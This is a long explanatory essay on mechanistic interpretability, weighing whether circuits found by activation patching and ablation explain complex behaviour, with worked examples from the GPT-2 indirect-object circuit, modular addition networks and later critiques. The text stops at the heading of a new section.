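# Do the circuits found in neural networks explain complex behaviour, or only statistical regularities?

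## What a circuit is, and three meanings of the objection

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. People design a language model's training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the trained model uses to turn a prompt into a next word. Training leaves those rules spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers often explain a particular behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is a small set of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that they think produces the behaviour.

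A standing objection to this work is roughly that circuits capture statistical regularities and leave complex or emergent behaviour unexplained. This objection combines several different complaints, and some of them are hard to hold at the same time. To see how they differ, one needs to know something about how researchers find and score circuits.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "mechanism" for whatever organisation of activations and transformations actually produces a behaviour, and "circuit" for a graph that describes it. (An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes between input and output.) Because a description can be partial or wrong, researchers can find a circuit without finding the mechanism.

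### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a long list of numbers for every token position, and these lists make up the residual stream. Each component of the model reads from the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything the components have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it as the next token.

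Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the larger the share of its position's content the head copies over. Researchers say a head attends to the positions from which it copies most. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, passes each result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies again to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

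Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is also a sum, with one term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge, a connection that carries an earlier component's output to a later one. A researcher can alter one term and leave the rest alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and a circuit keeps a small fraction of them.

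### Ablation

To learn whether a component matters for a task, researchers replace its output with something uninformative and see how the answer changes. This method is called ablation, and its several forms can give different results.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual level as if it were a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.

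So the choice of reference prompts affects which heads look important. Wang and colleagues studied a task that uses sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, but they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the task's own sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated, because that is true of all of them. Heads that detect the repetition could then have looked unimportant.

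Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its value on one other prompt. Its defenders argue that zeros and averages can push the network into states it never normally enters, whereas a resampled value is one the component really produces. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses resampling ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists another option, optimal ablation, in which the researcher learns the replacement constants by optimisation.

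### Activation patching

Patching is the more surgical relative of ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
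3. In the patched run it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the patched run yields "Paris" where the corrupted run did not, that component carries information that matters for the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means the patch did no better than the corrupted run and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating this for every head or block shows where the relevant information is.

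Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which replacements break the answer. In a variant called path patching, they confine the change to a single edge, so that only one later component receives the altered value.

The components a patch can reveal depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country a person leads. The swap exposes components that process who the leader is. It doesn't expose any components that detect that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

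Finding a full circuit takes many such experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that earlier studies had followed by hand. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric, then decides which units to analyse, such as whole heads or single neurons. The researcher then patches repeatedly, discarding whatever makes little difference. The paper's program, ACDC, automates this last step. It starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold the researcher sets. On a task about completing year ranges ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges.

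### Faithfulness

Individual patches say little about whether the surviving parts can do the job together. To test that, researchers run the model on clean prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's performance remains. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where each term is the chosen metric, averaged over the prompts. Take an invented case. The full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on clean prompts and −1.0 on corrupted ones. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference is 2.2. Faithfulness is then (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The circuit recovers four fifths of the distance between the corrupted and the clean answer.

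Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent, and that threshold is still in use. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and flattery in language models, applies it. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit does better on the metric than the whole model, and that study reports such scores without capping them at 1.

Some published percentages are calculated differently. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting anything. By that method, the invented circuit would score 2.2 / 3.0, or 0.73. Researchers dispute how much such choices change the scores. Even a perfect score means only that the kept parts suffice to reproduce one number, on average, for these prompts and this form of ablation.

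### The circuit for indirect objects

Most of the debate goes back to the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

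Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output, but it is easier to follow forwards. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the token has appeared before, and where. Induction heads supply much the same signal indirectly. Previous-token heads first copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and the induction heads then find that word by matching the second "John" to the copied information.

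The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up the repetition signal. Their output changes the queries of the three Name Mover heads so that they attend to "Mary" more than to either "John". The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to into the model's output.

Two further groups of heads fit the procedure less well. Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate hedges against confident mistakes. The researchers discovered the Backup Name Movers unexpectedly, when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit. Such compensation complicates any method that relies on ablation, because the remaining heads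 no longer behave quite as they do in the intact network.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and retains 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. The researchers left the MLP blocks running and did not analyse them, although ablating all those after the first layer destroys the behaviour. They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do.

By the standards of 2026 this is an early result on a very small model. It remains a standard test case, partly because so many people have checked it. Conmy and colleagues used it as a reference answer when testing ACDC. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) re-examines the edge between the S-Inhibition heads and a Name Mover to test whether a head's measured effect holds when another head changes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate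 in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same task to compare circuit sizes in ordinarily and adversarially trained models. Much of the evidence for and against circuits therefore concerns one sentence pattern, which is a reason for caution when either side generalises.

### What "emergent" means

In writing about language models, "emergent" often means that an ability appears abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. Their examples include three-digit addition, on which GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero. They also noted that a metric which gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. Barez and colleagues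 report that induction heads also form suddenly during training, just as a model gets sharply better at using patterns from earlier in its prompt.

The other use of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. Behaviour is emergent in this sense if it is best described at a higher level than that of its individual parts, just as the weather is best described without tracking single molecules.

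These two uses are distinct, because an ability can appear suddenly and still have a compact description in terms of components. Induction heads, for example, appear abruptly, but a circuit of two kinds of attention head describes what they do in small models quite well. Only the claim about levels, if it holds, gives a reason to expect circuits to fail.

### Three claims in one objection

The bluntest form of the objection, that circuits show only correlation, is wrong. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the field's methods using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung covers associations, or whether A goes along with B. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, gives evidence of this kind. Even if a probe can read "this prompt is harmful"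 from a layer, that layer may play no part in the model's refusal, since something earlier could be causing both the layer's activations and the refusal. The next rung covers interventions, or whether changing A changes B. Ablation and patching belong here. The researcher sets an activation and lets the rest of the network run, so a change in the output is an effect of that intervention.

But showing that a circuit affects a model's output does not yet explain the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that circuit studies want to claim the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour, while their evidence shows only that ablating it, in the chosen way, changes the output on the prompts tested. A more careful critic can object to this gap in at least three distinct ways.

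The most direct objection is that, although the measured effects are real, the circuit inferred from them fits the test prompts and the measuring method and may miss the mechanism. This concern applies to each step of the search. The reference prompts helped decide which heads counted as relevant in the IOI study, and ACDC would have produced a different graph with a different threshold. The technical issue is identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence fits only one explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accept part of the objection by defining "circuit" in a way that depends on the method. When they ran ACDC three times on the same kind of prompt, between 27 and 79 per cent of the edges failed to appear in all three results. The circuits nonetheless did much the same thing, so an unstable list of edges need not mean that the method has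 found nothing. Stronger evidence for the objection would be circuits that stop working on fresh prompts for the same task, or two circuits that score equally well but imply different computations.

Another critic accepts that the circuit is accurate but objects that the model itself has learned only statistical regularities. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit for simple arithmetic in Llama3-8B with a faithfulness of 0.96, then examined its neurons one by one. They found no procedure for subtraction. One neuron, for example, responds to subtraction prompts whose answer falls between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many shallow rules like this combine to produce the right answer often enough. If that is typical, a circuit can correctly explain a behaviour that is less impressive than it looked.

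These two objections weaken each other when made against the same circuit, though people do combine them. The evidence for shallow rules comes from circuit analysis, so anyone who holds that circuits merely mirror the test prompts can hardly cite the arithmetic circuit as proof of what language models really do. A critic could still apply each objection to a different circuit, or support the claim about shallow rules with other evidence, such as the pattern of a model's mistakes.

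The remaining claim is that even if the IOI circuit is right, such successes will never add up to an account of complex behaviour. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large models are complex systems with countless weak interactions between their parts, and that researchers should study them from the top down. To answer this, researchers would need a circuit-level account of something complex that lets people predict what the model will do where a higher-level description does not. A higher faithfulness score on a small task would not be enough, nor would a circuit that holds up on new prompts.

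The IOI result gives little guidance on this last point, since Wang and colleagues chose the task in part because a simple, interpretable algorithm solves it. Conmy and colleagues describe choosing a clearly defined behaviour as normal practice, because the resulting circuit is easier to interpret. This is a sensible way to begin, but it means that the best-studied circuits come from the tasks most likely to have circuits that are easy to interpret.

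## The case that circuits are real mechanisms

Researchers who defend circuits start from the difference between information a network contains and information it uses. A probe can detect only what the network contains. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the unit that holds the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, so someone relying on probes might well conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. But overwriting that unit with any value leaves the answer unchanged.

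The same gap appears in trained models. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older Google language model, to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. With probes, they could read the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but when they intervened on the model, they found only a few locations where that information affected the answer.

Saphra and Wiegreffe recall in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that many badly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They note that "mechanistic", in its narrow technical sense, requires a causal claim about what happens inside the model. Circuit research meets that requirement because it intervenes on the model's internals. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude most early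 work in the field, including the account of induction heads.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. To show what it computes, defenders rely on a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if swapping one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the matching activations in the network. Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm specifies what the patched output should be.

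Suppose a network adds three digits, and we hypothesise that it computes (a + b) + c and stores the subtotal a + b at some location L. We test this with two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).

1. In the algorithm, start from (1, 2, 3) and replace the subtotal 1 + 2 with the other input's subtotal, 4 + 5. The algorithm then adds the original c, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, run (4, 5, 6) and store the activations at L. Then run (1, 2, 3) and overwrite L with the stored values.
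3. Compare the two outputs. The hypothesis predicts that the network will also give 12.

Other outputs would suggest other explanations. An output of 6 would mean that the network doesn't use L. An output of 9 would fit a location that holds only a, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and 15 would fit one that already holds the complete sum. A patching experiment that measured only whether the output changed would not distinguish between 9, 12 and 15.

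One match proves little, so the equality has to hold for every pair of inputs. In symbols,

A(x, with S set as on x′) = N(x, with L set as on x′) for all x and x′

where A is the algorithm, N the network, S the algorithm's variable and L the matching location. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. The location that is supposed to hold c needs the same test.

Real networks rarely pass the swap test in full. The labels in the BERT experiment came from a known tree-shaped algorithm, which combines the relations between words into relations between phrases. BERT got 88 per cent of the test items right, against 46 per cent for an older kind of network. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 items, tried swaps between every pair, and looked for the largest subset within which every swap gave the predicted result. For BERT, they found sizeable subsets for almost every variable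 in the tree. The subsets for the older network were much smaller. So the algorithm describes what BERT does on only some inputs, but the method identifies those inputs.

*Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 theory paper, extends these swaps to variables spread across many parts of a network. This flexibility needs limits, because if any mapping between algorithm and activations is allowed, a match is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

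### Testing the circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that mattered in the IOI task and also tested what those heads do. They used the weights to calculate what each Name Mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

They then examined the signal that a name has occurred before. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that gave a different signal about the repeated name's position. This did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the figure was under 8 per cent. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first stood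 and hardly anything about which name it was, which no faithfulness score could have shown.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. One is faithfulness, measured by how much of the model's logit difference the circuit retains, which was 87 per cent. Faithfulness alone is not enough. If a model contains two redundant circuits and needs only one of them to succeed, either would score perfectly by itself, and a researcher who found one would miss half of the mechanism.

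Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this. If the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, then removing a group of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model equally. Formally, for every group K of heads in the circuit C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

where M is the full model and F is the average logit difference. There are too many groups to try them all. Random groups and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up groups head by head to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09. The intact model's entire logit difference is only 3.56, so the circuit clearly fails the hardest version of this test.

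The remaining criterion, minimality, requires each head to affect the result once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, and some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the Negative and Backup Name Movers, and found it about as faithful as the full one. Faithfulness alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the full circuit. Removing random groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the greedy search did similar damage to both.

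In the more persuasive test, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

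This is good evidence, because the researchers had not used such prompts to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge its limits. With enough effort, someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The model still chose "Mary" about three times in four, although it would have had no name left to output if it discarded every repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

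### Modular addition

The most complete reverse-engineering in this literature is of a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump called grokking.

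Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and treats b in the same way. Its attention and MLP layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

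For each candidate answer c, the last step computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, whatever the frequency w. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network adds up the results for five frequencies, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. A combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximates the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits with an error below 0.55 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70 per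 cent.

In the most demanding test, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values calculated from their theory's formulas. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. This test goes further than the usual faithfulness test, which leaves the circuit's own components running.

They also used the algorithm to examine training with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. But excluded loss rose, which means the network had come to depend on the trigonometric method for the training pairs, and restricted loss began to fall. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came afterwards, while weight decay, a training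 rule that shrinks weights, was removing the memorised answers.

So the circuit was forming well before the network's answers showed it, which matters for the later question of abrupt abilities. The measures are weak as a warning system, though, because Nanda and colleagues could only tell which frequencies to track from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Later work did make predictions of another kind. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked could go back to memorising and that some networks would grok only partially, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

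### A different algorithm for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform learned a different way to get the same answers, which they named the Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds two angles, which requires the network to multiply one input's values by the other's. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. This method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8,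 although the sums differ.

This weakness shows up in the formulas for the logit of a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues restricted the uniform-attention network to one of its circles at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because the circles are weak on different pairs of numbers. When the researchers trained new networks with progressively more ordinary attention, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on their width.

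Many networks learned neither. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its number representations fitted a circle almost perfectly. Just 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones met that standard. The researchers left detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

These results both support and weaken the defenders' case. The Clock and Pizza networks learned the same task and both got every sum right, so a description of regularities in the task could not have told them apart, but examining their internals did. This difference also means that a circuit found in one network is weak evidence about the next. In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call the field practically doomed if every network could develop its own procedure for the same task. That seems too strong, because an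 explanation of one widely used model would still be worth having, although researchers would need to start again with each new one.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the difference is more superficial than it looks. They see both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow the possibilities to one. From this they predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in Clock networks, Pizza networks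 and plain MLPs.

Whether these count as one algorithm or two therefore depends on the level of description. The finer level is the useful one for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because only the Pizza algorithm works poorly on opposite numbers.

### Training, scale and random seeds

Language models are harder to compare because nobody has a formula for their neurons. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved throughout training. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI, at different points across 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

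Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect of each main step in the IOI circuit came from the expected type of head. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and larger models gave similar results.

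The circuits differed in detail and grew with model size. The smallest model that learned the task had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Heads that lower the score of repeated names work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help Pythia, where they lower the score of the wrong name. More importantly, the measures track how much of the behaviour one known algorithm explains, so at 50 per cent, other mechanisms may account for the rest. Tigges and colleagues caution that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

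Later work has mostly supported the view that the algorithm stays stable even when the parts carrying it out vary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares very small Pythia models trained from different random starting points. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in each model.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying it. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, and check whether the altered versions can still be traced to their original model from their internal representations. They calibrated the test on 600 transformers built to carry out six known algorithms. On indirect object identification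 (IOI), agreement was high within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, but low between them, at 0.13. These results fit the differences reported in earlier circuit studies, but they aren't fully independent support because Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which parts lay outside the circuit.

The number of heads needed to switch a model's answer can vary a lot even between near-identical models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of one Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. They copied in the outputs of a set of heads from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. One head was enough in some runs, while others needed two and still others at least three, although the runs were about equally accurate.

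He and colleagues also examined how often this kind of evidence leads to false claims when the sample is small. With 100 prompts, more than the 70 that Tigges and colleagues used for IOI, false claims about circuits were accepted 38 per cent of the time when the true value was just short of the threshold. The procedure that He and colleagues developed keeps testing until the chance of a false claim falls below a level set in advance. In seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, it certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, so chance is a poor explanation for these results. The certificates do not settle whether this kind of swap reveals how the model normally works.

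One recent result is harder to reconcile with the view that circuits are real mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. It measures how consistently the same components rank among the most important tenth across different examples of a task. Early in training, this reuse was between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the task. For IOI, it later settled at 19 to 26 per cent, then fell to 7 per cent after a final stage of training on selected data. The algorithm could still be the same, as it was when heads changed in Pythia, but a single list of components would then describe it poorly.

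### What the case depends on

These findings show that circuits are mechanisms only if the measured effects reflect how the intact model works. But once the Backup Name Movers began to compensate, Wang and colleagues were measuring a model that no longer worked like the one they wanted to explain. The large gaps found by the greedy search may have a similar cause, or the circuit may be missing parts. This is less of a problem for the modular addition result, because replacing neurons with close approximations of their usual values barely changes how the rest of the network runs.

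The effects must also hold beyond the prompts used to find them. This is also easier to check for modular addition, because the network has only 12,769 possible inputs and researchers can test them all. Researchers found the IOI circuit using 15 sentence templates. Adding one sentence about Mary produced attention patterns that had never appeared with those templates.

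## The case that circuits reflect the prompts and the measuring method

Critics who make this objection accept that patching measures real effects, but each measurement covers only one prompt and one replacement value. To get a circuit, a researcher averages these effects over many prompts and keeps whatever passes a threshold. Researchers who call the result the mechanism are making a further inference from these measurements.

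Averaging an edge's effect over many prompts can hide how much the effect varies between them. Suppose edge A changes the logit difference by 0.4 on every prompt, edge B changes it by 0.8 on half the prompts, and edge C changes it by 2.0 on a tenth of them, with B and C having no effect on the rest. The averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, A and B enter the circuit and look equally important, while C is left out, although it has the largest effect of the three when it is active. A different mix of prompts would produce a different circuit from the same model.

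"Mechanism" also means more than a set of parts that matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A merely descriptive model can capture a regularity without capturing the causal structure behind it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers need to find out both what each component does and how its work depends on the others. Wang and colleagues partly answered those questions for indirect object identification (IOI). An automated search such as ACDC returns a list of edges that matter and does not try to explain what they carry.

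### Claims about what would have happened

Above association and intervention, Pearl's ladder has a third level, for counterfactuals. These concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues place the typical circuit claim on this level and its evidence one level down. Their example of evidence from intervention is patching head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, one of the Name Movers. For that head, claims on the three levels would look like this:

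- **Association:** the head's activity goes along with the name the model chooses.
- **Intervention:** patching the head changes the answer, on average, over the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on this prompt, the model would have given a different answer if the head's output had been different.

Patching experiments support the claim that intervening on head 9.6 changes the model's output. Calling the head "the IOI mechanism" also implies that the model needs it for indirect object identification (IOI) and that no other component does the same job. Patching doesn't establish either of these claims.

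In Pearl's scheme, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened, changing one thing, and working out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step.

This part of their argument seems weaker for neural networks than for medicine or economics, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again without the drug. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) criticise circuit research in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, but they accept that a component's effect has one exact value once the prompt and its corrupted version are fixed. A narrower form of the objection still holds, because the researcher must choose the replacement value and which later components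 to hold fixed. Even an exact answer for one prompt doesn't show whether other components could have produced the same output, or whether the network processes the next prompt the same way.

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often the wording of papers goes beyond their evidence. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, label 186 claims from 50 papers, and had seven models repeat the classification. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording belonged to a higher level than the method. Circuit papers had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent. Some of this is convention, because the labels treat "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, when the writer may just mean the one they found. Excluding cases that rest only on such phrases lowers the overall figure to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that these figures describe wording and are not evidence that the findings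 are unreliable.

### What has to be true for a circuit to be the mechanism

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. One example is the average fall in the logit difference, over all prompts of a given kind, when a head's output is replaced with its value on a prompt with other names. A patching experiment estimates this quantity directly. It can also show which parts of the model normally produce the answer, but only if certain further conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. If they fail, several explanations may fit the results equally well, and more results of the same kind will not show which is correct.

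In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three such assumptions for activation patching:

- The circuit includes every causal route to the answer.
- Patching does not activate routes that are dormant in a normal run.
- The metric, such as the logit difference, captures the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

The IOI study gives a reason to doubt the assumption about dormant routes, because the Backup Name Movers took over the copying when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers.

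Lin and Liu argue that researchers rarely state these assumptions and instead offer validation scores such as faithfulness. They audited ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. A single coder rated how causal each abstract's claim was, whether the paper stated and tested its assumptions, and whether it conflated a validation score with support for a causal claim. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None had a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score in place of the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods.

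Two coders then rated 30 papers and found no section on assumptions in any of them. They counted between 19 and 26 that relied on validation scores, depending on how disagreements were settled. The lack of assumptions sections means little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has one. The coders agreed on only 57 per cent of papers when judging how far the assumptions were disclosed. Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers deliberately and do not present the results as an estimate of how common the problem is.

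Lin and Liu's verdict that the IOI study contains no falsifiability test seems too harsh. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion was such a test, and they reported that their circuit failed its hardest version. Still, Lin and Liu are right that a high faithfulness score can't replace a test of this kind. A defender of circuits can accept this as a fault in how the research is done, because Lin and Liu's remedy doesn't require giving up on circuits. Borrowing from economics, they propose that researchers list their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

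### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

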